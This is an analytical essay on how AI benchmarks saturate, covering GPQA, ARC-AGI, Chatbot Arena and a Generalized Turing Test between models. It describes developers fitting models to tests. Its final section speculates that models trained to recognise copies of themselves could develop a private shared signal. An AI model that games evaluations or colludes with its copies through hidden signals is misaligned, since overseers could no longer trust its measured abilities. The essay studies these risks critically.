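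GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, illustrates the second assumption. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, says that models that do well on GPQA can also answer similar questions. This is a more modest claim than the one people sometimes make, that GPQA tests whether a model can do science at the level of a PhD. A scientist also has to decide which questions are worth asking and work on them for months without an answer key.

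The third assumption is fairly safe for people because their abilities tend to go together, so an IQ test can help predict how someone will do at school or work. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* warns that we can't assume this of AI, because its abilities "aren't bundled in the same way". In May 2026, when GPQA was already saturated, Burnham's colleagues laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and asked models at which step of the instructions each part was first used. Burnham reports in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) that the best models got about 40% right. People could apparently do the task in well under half an hour, though Epoch tested this only informally. A person who could answer graduate-level physics and chemistry questions but couldn't follow furniture instructions would be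 very unusual.

A deeper objection is that having many skills isn't the same as being intelligent. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, a system is more intelligent the more skill it gains at unfamiliar tasks and the less built-in knowledge and practice it needs to do so.

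Suppose two machines, neither with a built-in strategy, win 98% of their games of a new card game, one after ten million practice games and the other after only 20 games. They are equally skilled, but Chollet would call the second far more intelligent, a difference the score doesn't show. He argued that developers can use unlimited training data or built-in knowledge to reach almost any level of skill at a chosen task without making a system better at learning other things.

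Mathematics is an obvious subject for doing that. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* attributes much of the recent progress to mathematical answers being right or wrong, which lets models learn from their mistakes. Astra's score on FrontierMath came from an enormous amount of training, so on Chollet's definition it is little evidence of how intelligent Astra is. The newly solved open problems are better evidence, because nobody could have trained a model on their solutions. They show that Astra can go beyond its training data, but not how efficiently it learned to do so.

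Chollet's definition is useful for predicting how a machine will cope with work its developers didn't prepare it for. It matters less to someone who needs a theorem proved, or who worries that a model could break into a computer network, since an inefficient learner can end up just as skilled. I think a saturated benchmark is quite strong evidence of what a machine can do, but only weak evidence of what it could learn to do.

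### Saturation as a record of progress

One reply to the pessimists is that saturation is a sign of success. Akhtar and colleagues themselves say that if a benchmark was valid, saturation means that models have mastered the task. Mint recalls a set of school mathematics problems on which, five years ago, children aged nine to twelve scored 60% and OpenAI's best system scored 55%, a result that delighted OpenAI's researchers. Models later saturated the test, and nobody seriously doubts that they can now do school arithmetic, although Burnham has found a question in it that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly gets wrong.

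Burnham argues that a benchmark can be worth building even if models saturate it on the day of its release, because it can replace an impression that models are good at something with a number. GPQA lasted longer than most benchmarks, from late 2023 until the winter of 2025, which he credits to the effort that went into having experts check each other's questions.

A saturated benchmark still sets a lower limit on a model's ability but no longer sets an upper limit, which some decisions depend on. A developer who wants to show that a model is too weak to do something dangerous needs a test that the model fails. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* uses Claude Opus 4.6 as an example. The research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate for Opus 4.6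 was 12 hours, but the confidence interval extended up to 60 hours because the model had succeeded at over 80% of the tasks and too few hard ones remained.

Harder tasks would let a saturated benchmark measure further progress for a while. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch is developing MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model must recreate an existing program without seeing its code. The programs range from a few lines to about a hundred thousand, and in principle the test could include the largest ever written. But models completed many of the early tasks before the benchmark was ready for release.

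### Combining many benchmarks

A saturated test can also remain useful as part of a larger collection. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) observes that companies choose different benchmarks and often replace saturated ones from one model to the next. This makes it difficult to compare models from different companies, or even successive models from the same one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, puts them on a common scale. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* sets out the method, which resembles the Rasch model. Each model *m* has an overall capability *C*ₘ, each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D*_b and a steepness *a*_b, and the predicted score is

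1 / (1 + e^(−*a*_b(*C*ₘ − *D*_b))).

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. No model has to take every benchmark, as long as the sets of benchmarks that models take overlap. If one model took benchmarks A and B and another took B and C, their scores on B link A and C. A saturated benchmark hardly affects the comparison between the newest models, but it still connects them to older models that scored poorly on it.

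In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. The index still ranked the leading models after several of the best-known tests had become saturated. Epoch AI also found that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, in an almost straight line. However, the 90% confidence interval for the older model o3 ran from 145.3 to 148.5, and if the uncertainty is similar for newer models, a two-point lead is not decisive.

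A combined index can separate the best models only if some of its benchmarks are still hard for them. Using one also assumes that a single number can describe a model reasonably well, which is close to assuming that a model good at one kind of task is good at others. Epoch's separate indices show that this doesn't always hold. Astra leads in mathematics with a record 170, but Fable 5.1 beats it in software engineering by 167 to 164. Neither model is better at both, so someone choosing between them would want the separate scores.

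It also isn't clear what the overall number measures. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* notes that the number used to closely track the logarithm of METR's task lengths, and suggests that it may partly reflect how long a model can reason coherently. That would be an important part of general intelligence, but the index can't measure abilities that none of its benchmarks test. Epoch acknowledges that the index inherits most of its benchmarks' limitations, including the possibility that developers have optimised for particular tests.

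Burnham proposes giving up some of the convenience of the usual benchmark, which consists of short text questions that experts can answer and computers can mark. Researchers could use pictures, longer tasks or problems that no person has solved. They could also accept answers that are hard to grade and rely on people who already judge such work for a living. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, marked solutions by AI systems using the same criteria they applied to the contestants' solutions. This approach relies on human judgment, as a Turing test does, but the judges assess the work itself rather than whether a human produced it.

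### Should people be the yardstick?

All these benchmarks compare machines with people, if only because people wrote the questions and decided what was difficult. In August 2026, *Science* published "The next Turing tests", by seven researchers who want to stop treating human likeness as the measure of progress. One of them, Hernández-Orallo, had earlier proposed replacing human judges with machines.

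*Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), published by the Cambridge research centre CHIA, summarises a proposal co-written by someone who works there. The proposal rejects the idea of a single ladder leading up to human intelligence and beyond, and offers three other standpoints. "Diversity" concerns whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. "Partnership" concerns whether people who work with it become more capable or lose their skills, and "systemicity" concerns its wider effects on society.

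The first standpoint fits benchmark evidence well. Astra's separate scores in mathematics and software engineering are more useful to an employer than their average, and neither score requires a comparison with a person. This standpoint would also avoid French's seagull problem, in which a test of flight rejects anything that flies differently from a seagull.

The other two are much harder to turn into a fixed benchmark. To learn whether a tutoring program makes pupils better at mathematics, researchers have to follow the pupils for months and test what they can do without it. That is too slow for training, so developers would be tempted to use a quicker substitute, such as pupils' ratings of how helpful the program is. They could then train a tutor that pupils like but learn little from.

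## Do tests that keep changing solve the problem?

A fixed benchmark becomes less useful over time because models improve while its questions stay the same. Researchers have responded by replacing the questions, sometimes along with the test's whole format, or by letting judges ask whatever they like. Both methods make memorized answers much less useful. But some part of the test always stays the same, such as the type of question or the judges' preferences, and models can learn that instead.

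### Questions chosen to defeat current models

One way to renew a test is to keep only questions that current models get wrong. *SWAG* (2018) introduced an automatic filter to do this for 113,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Each question describes a moment in a video and offers four endings. One is the real caption of the next moment, and a computer generated the other three. The filter repeatedly splits the questions at random into a training set and a test set. Classifiers learn from the training set to spot wrong endings, and the filter replaces the ones they spot in the test set. Finally, people remove any "wrong" endings that seem realistic.

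This made the questions hard for the models that did the filtering, but not for better ones. Within months, Google released BERT, a much stronger language model that came close to human accuracy on SWAG. The filter had removed the giveaways that older models could detect, and BERT could apparently find others. The team then built *HellaSwag* (2019), with longer descriptions and harder wrong endings. Later models solved that too, along with WinoGrande, whose designers had filtered its pronoun problems in a similar way.

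People can look for weaknesses that no existing classifier would detect. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), researchers at UNC Chapel Hill and Facebook asked people to write questions that a current model would get wrong. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "Ana skipped lunch" follows from "Ana has eaten nothing since breakfast". The researchers collected questions in three rounds. After each round they set aside a new test set and trained a new model, so writers in the later rounds worked against a model trained on earlier questions.

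This resembles adversarial judging, although the writers adapted between rounds, not within a conversation. The results also support the view that learning a demanding test can build real ability. Models trained on the new questions got the best scores at the time on several older benchmarks of the same kind, while the new test set remained difficult. In 2020, Facebook's researchers extended the method to other language tasks with Dynabench, a website where people try to write questions that a current model will get wrong.

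As with Humanity's Last Exam, questions chosen this way are unfair to the models used to choose them. Suppose two models each answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. On questions that people kept because the first model failed them, the first model scores 0% and the second 80%, although they are equally good. Replacing the target model after each round stops any one model from being at this disadvantage for long, but the questions still test the targets' weaknesses more than those of other models. The method also saves less human time than a fixed benchmark, because people have to keep writing questions even though a computer marks the answers.

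### New questions of the same kind

LiveBench, launched in 2024, regularly replaces its questions and takes some from recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. A model can't have memorised the answer to a question that didn't exist when its training ended. But the types of question change much more slowly, so a model that has trained on thousands of old competition problems is well prepared for next month's, and may have gained real mathematical ability from them. Refreshing the questions therefore deals with contamination but doesn't prevent saturation.

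Contamination may not distort rankings much. Mitropolsky and colleagues list the rankings of six language models on LiveBench and on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The order is the same, except that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro swap first and second place. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, and all of them might have gained equally from seeing old questions. Still, the result is consistent with the ImageNet re-test, where new pictures lowered the scores but hardly changed the ranking.

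Scores are harder to compare over time on a refreshed test than on a fixed one. If one model scores 70% on the January questions and another scores 73% on the June questions, the June questions may have been easier. To find out, the organisers have to run the older model on the June questions, which they can't do once its developer withdraws it.

### ARC-AGI-1 and 2

The ARC-AGI puzzles are the longest-running attempt to keep ahead of models by replacing the whole test. Chollet published the first version in 2019 with his paper defining intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells on a side. The same rule, such as "remove everything except the largest shape", turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, which takes people about 30 seconds. Because every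 puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, memorised answers and statistics from a large body of text should not help.

The first version remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that the best of 913 teams in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, using a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, the best entry reached 53.5% with a network that kept training on each puzzle's examples while solving it. Language models made little progress until late 2024, when developers began training them to reason at length before answering. The foundation considers detecting this new ability the benchmark's main success, because other tests of the time had missed it.

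ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same kind of grid but rules that took several steps to work out. More than 400 people tried the puzzles to confirm they were solvable, and needed about five minutes for each. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. By July 2026, sixteen months after the test's release, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

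Both versions kept their official test puzzles private, but the private puzzles closely resembled the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could exploit this. A model invents puzzles in the same style, solves them and checks the solutions by computer, then trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of invented puzzles, few of the private ones would be unfamiliar. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of plain numbers and no mention of ARC-AGI, used ARC-AGI's colour code in its reasoning, referring to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC-AGI material in training, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from that.

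A much smaller system better shows how far practice on the format alone can go. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports on a network with 75 million adjustable values, tiny by current standards, which the company trained from scratch on ARC-AGI data. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. With two attempts at each puzzle, it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set but only about 17% of the ARC-AGI-2 set. If the company's own figures are right, a system with no general knowledge can do well on the first version, but most of what it learns doesn't help with the second, even though the grids look the same. Replacing the test therefore worked against this kind of specialist, but only for a while against large language models.

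### ARC-AGI-3, a game without instructions

For the third version, the foundation switched from static to interactive reasoning, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the first major format change since 2019. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to explore, infer the goal and the rules, and then plan. The foundation also deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, and published only 25 of the 135 games.

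The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level, not that a typical person would finish them all. The foundation discarded or revised any game that failed this standard.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. If a reference player needs *h* actions to finish a level and the machine needs *a*, the machine's score for that level is

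(*h*/*a*)²,

up to a cap slightly above 100%. The reference is roughly the median of the people who finished the level. A machine that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first contributes only a fifteenth of the total. A score of 10% therefore doesn't mean that a model won one game in ten.

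When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. A model could get that score by finishing only the first of five levels at human speed in about four of the 55 games used to test commercial models. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists some later scores.

| Model | Official or Standard harness score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at release) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
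| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The last figure dates from September 2026, less than six months after the release. By then, Astra had also scored 99.9% on the same games under different conditions.

### Why Astra has two scores

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the harness, the software that controls things like a model's tools and memory during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Under it, a model keeps the notes it chooses to write from one move to the next, but not its hidden reasoning. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features offered by the model's developer. For Astra, these preserve the hidden reasoning between moves and condense the earlier parts of a long game.

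Solving a game on the Standard harness is a little like having a new person make each move after reading the previous player's notes. If the notes leave out why a plan failed, the next player may try it again. The results for different amounts of reasoning suggest that this mattered a lot.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
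| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Even without extended reasoning, Astra did far better with the adapter than it did at maximum effort on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, it did twice as well with no extended reasoning as with a little. This may be because, without extended reasoning, it worked things out in its visible replies, which the harness kept, instead of in hidden reasoning, which the harness threw away.

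OpenAI had raised the issue in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI said the low score had puzzled it because Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol reached 38.3% once OpenAI turned on both memory features. Chollet replied that testers could not use a harness that was made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but could use general settings available to every customer if they reported the settings and their cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

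Tests of specialised harnesses support Chollet's distinction. Researchers at Duke University built one with knowledge of a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers had supplied the strategy. The foundation makes the same point with a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying a person's moves. By contrast, OpenAI's memory features contain no strategy for the games and worked on the private ones.

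There is a case for each of Astra's scores. The Standard harness gives every model the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks that a future general intelligence should be able to cope with them. The adapter is closer to how people took the test, because they could remember what they had tried, although they had no notepad. But comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had itself published. Astra did much better than Sol under either set of conditions, scoring 62.7% against 7.8% on the Standard harness and 99.9% against 38.3% with OpenAI's memory features, although OpenAI itself ran the test that gave Sol 38.3%.

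### Had the models learned the games or the genre?

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected machines to need many more actions than people even after they learned to win. OpenAI's launch announcement quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, calling the result "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

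Counting actions measures how much experience a machine needs during the game. Chollet's definition of intelligence also accounts for experience before the game, which the score can't include. A person who had played thousands of similar games would need fewer actions too. The foundation tries to exclude systems that developers have prepared specially for ARC-AGI-3, but it can't inspect the training data of a commercial model.

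Claude Opus 5, for example, jumped to 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize attributed to stronger logical reasoning. The model also translated games into algebra, which the testers had not seen before. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games. Guanghan Ning then tested the model on Witness, his private collection of interactive puzzles, where it improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle built from common game mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

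Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. An ordinary mixture of general and specific improvement would probably also produce a smaller gain on a different test. The results from Witness concern Opus 5, so they don't show whether Astra's much higher score has the same weakness.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. Every game in ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and a definite goal, and many real problems have neither. The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether an AI can improve itself. It has always said that its benchmarks would have to change as models improved, and on that view each replacement is a success because it identifies something that models can't yet do. But each benchmark is being replaced sooner than the last, and building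 the third version took an in-house game studio and 486 human testers. Astra is also still more expensive than people. Its best run cost about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

### Letting the public vote

Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions or answer keys. Visitors to the website ask two unnamed language models any question they like and vote for the answer they prefer. The site ranks the models from these votes, much as chess federations rank players from their games. This is human judging on a very large scale, but it is not a Turing-style test, because both respondents are machines and visitors are judging which answer is better rather than trying to identify a human.

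The questions are always new, but voters' tastes and the subjects they like to ask about change slowly, so developers can optimise for both. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies tested several versions of a model privately on the Arena before release and could withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The researchers also estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. Training on even limited extra Arena data could improve a model's performance by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test made from the same kind of questions. The researchers conclude that companies fitted their models to the Arena and not to quality in general.

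The Arena's organisers replied that any developer could submit models, and that it wasn't unfair if some chose to run more tests than others. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of favouritism, but choosing among many versions distorts the results even when everyone is free to do it. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and random error in the votes gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points. The version with the highest score will look about 20 points better than it is.

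Fresh votes after the release would correct this kind of error. They wouldn't correct the other effect of choosing among versions, because some versions really do please voters more, perhaps by being friendlier or longer-winded, and new voters with the same tastes would prefer them again. The Arena would then be measuring what people like quite accurately, but treating the result as a measure of ability would be a mistake.

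### Machines that imitate each other

The Generalized Turing Test of Mitropolsky and colleagues replaces human judges with models that ask their own questions. To find out whether model A can pass as model B, an instance of B questions a hidden witness. Half the time the witness is another instance of B, and half the time it is A with instructions to imitate B. The judge then says whether the witness is the same model as itself. A passes against B if

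Pr(B is right) ≤ 1/2 + ε,

where ε is the largest distinguishing advantage that the experimenter will tolerate. If ε is 0.1, A passes as long as B is right in no more than 60% of games.

The test is based on the idea that if A can do everything B can do, including talk like B, then B cannot expose A. Passing does not necessarily produce a consistent ranking, however, because A may pass against B and B against C while C exposes A. In the experiment, with ε set to zero, A also passed against C in just under 60% of the possible chains of this kind. The researchers therefore also gave each model an average score, half for fooling other models and half for judging correctly.

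They ran 2,160 games between nine language models, with 25 to 40 games for each combination of witness and judge.

| Model | Fooled other models | Judged correctly | Average | Artificial Analysis rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 81.0% | 76.9% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 77.2% | 74.7% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 55.0% | 72.9% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5% | 68.0% | 70.8% | 4 |
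| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.5% | 56.8% | 65.6% | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.5% | 57.8% | 57.1% | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 49.5% | 44.8% | 47.1% | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.5% | 51.3% | 45.4% | 8 |
| Ministral 8B | 38.0% | 51.0% | 44.5% | 9 |

The averages put the models in almost the same order as the Artificial Analysis index, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped. This is striking for a game with no prepared questions, but it is fairly easy to achieve when the models range from small and cheap to the best available in spring 2026. The top four models' averages are also close together. Neither imitation nor judging alone ranks the models as well. GPT-5.4, for example, was the best imitator but only sixth as a judge.

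Even with an automated judge, it can still be unclear whether an imitator passed because it was good or because the judge was bad. As a judge, GPT-5.4 caught Gemini in 36 of 38 games and Opus in 39 of 40, but it recognised itself in only 7 of the 39 games where the witness really was GPT-5.4. It called almost every witness an impostor, so its accuracy against Gemini was about 56% with the two cases weighted equally, and Gemini passes if ε is 0.1. Ministral made the opposite mistake. It recognised itself in all 25 games, but it also accepted Qwen as itself in 23 of 25.

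The better judges benefited from asking more questions. In a smaller experiment with a fixed number of turns, Opus's success rate against Gemini rose from 40% with one turn to 90% with three or more. Extra turns made no difference when Ministral judged Gemini, which suggests that follow-up questions help only if the judge can think of good ones.

### Imitating a model's manner

Many of the questions were about style. Of the games that included any recognisable probing, 88.5% had at least one question about the witness's identity, formatting or typical behaviour, and 62.6% had at least one about science, logic, facts or programming. Only 7.2% relied solely on questions from the second group. In one game, Opus asked Gemini whether it was performing "Claude-ness" more than usual. Gemini admitted that its answers had been theatrical. Opus was suspicious of such a well-judged confession but still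 accepted Gemini as another Claude.

The researchers repeated some games with instructions to ignore style and identity and to ask at least one substantive question. The share of games in which Opus caught Gemini fell from 55% to 4%, and the share in which it caught Qwen fell from 96% to 28%. Adding an instruction to ask difficult questions raised these figures to 20% and 60%. Opus still caught Ministral in 96% of games under both sets of instructions. Differences in ability were therefore enough for Opus to identify a much weaker model, but it had recognised Gemini, its closest rival, almost entirely by manner.

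A second version of the game lets the imitator question a specimen of the target beforehand. In the experiment with fixed numbers of questions, one question to the specimen was enough for Gemini to fool Opus every time. More preparation didn't always help, because some models reduced the specimen to a list of mannerisms and gave a caricature that was easier to detect. The overall ranking hardly changed, but the results for particular pairs suggest that access to the target can matter as much as ability.

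The game has no fixed questions, but each judge is a fixed program, so a developer can still train an imitator on the replies the judge accepts. This works even though the possible conversations are infinite, because training only needs to cover the ones the judge tends to start.

### If the game became the training objective

Mitropolsky and colleagues suggest using the game as a training objective, with imitators and judges improving together, as in generative adversarial networks. How well the game would still work as a test depends on which side the developers train.

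If they train only the imitator, the judge remains a fixed target. Training both avoids this, but the judge could only guess when facing a perfect imitator, so every pair of models would tie, which is a form of saturation. A tie with B would show only that A can do what B can think of asking about. It couldn't show that A was better than B at anything, because giving a better answer than B would reveal A as the imitator.

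The judge can also take a shortcut. To prove a point about their definitions, the researchers imagine a model with a password in its configuration. The judge asks for the password, which every other instance of the model knows and an imitator that has never met the model doesn't. Such a password could arise without developers adding it deliberately. If training rewards a model for recognising copies of itself, one easy solution is a private signal that all copies share, such as an odd reply to an odd question. The model would then judge almost perfectly without knowing more or reasoning better. Imitators allowed to question a specimen first could discover the signal, but only if they happened to ask the right question.

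The game could still work as a test if the judge took no part in the training. The researchers' most general version allows this because the judge can be a different model from both the imitator and the target. Developers would have to keep that judge out of training and replace it once they had consulted it often enough to learn how it judges. They would also need a good judge, and experimenters can check this by testing whether it recognises genuine copies of the target and catches a weak imitator such as Ministral.
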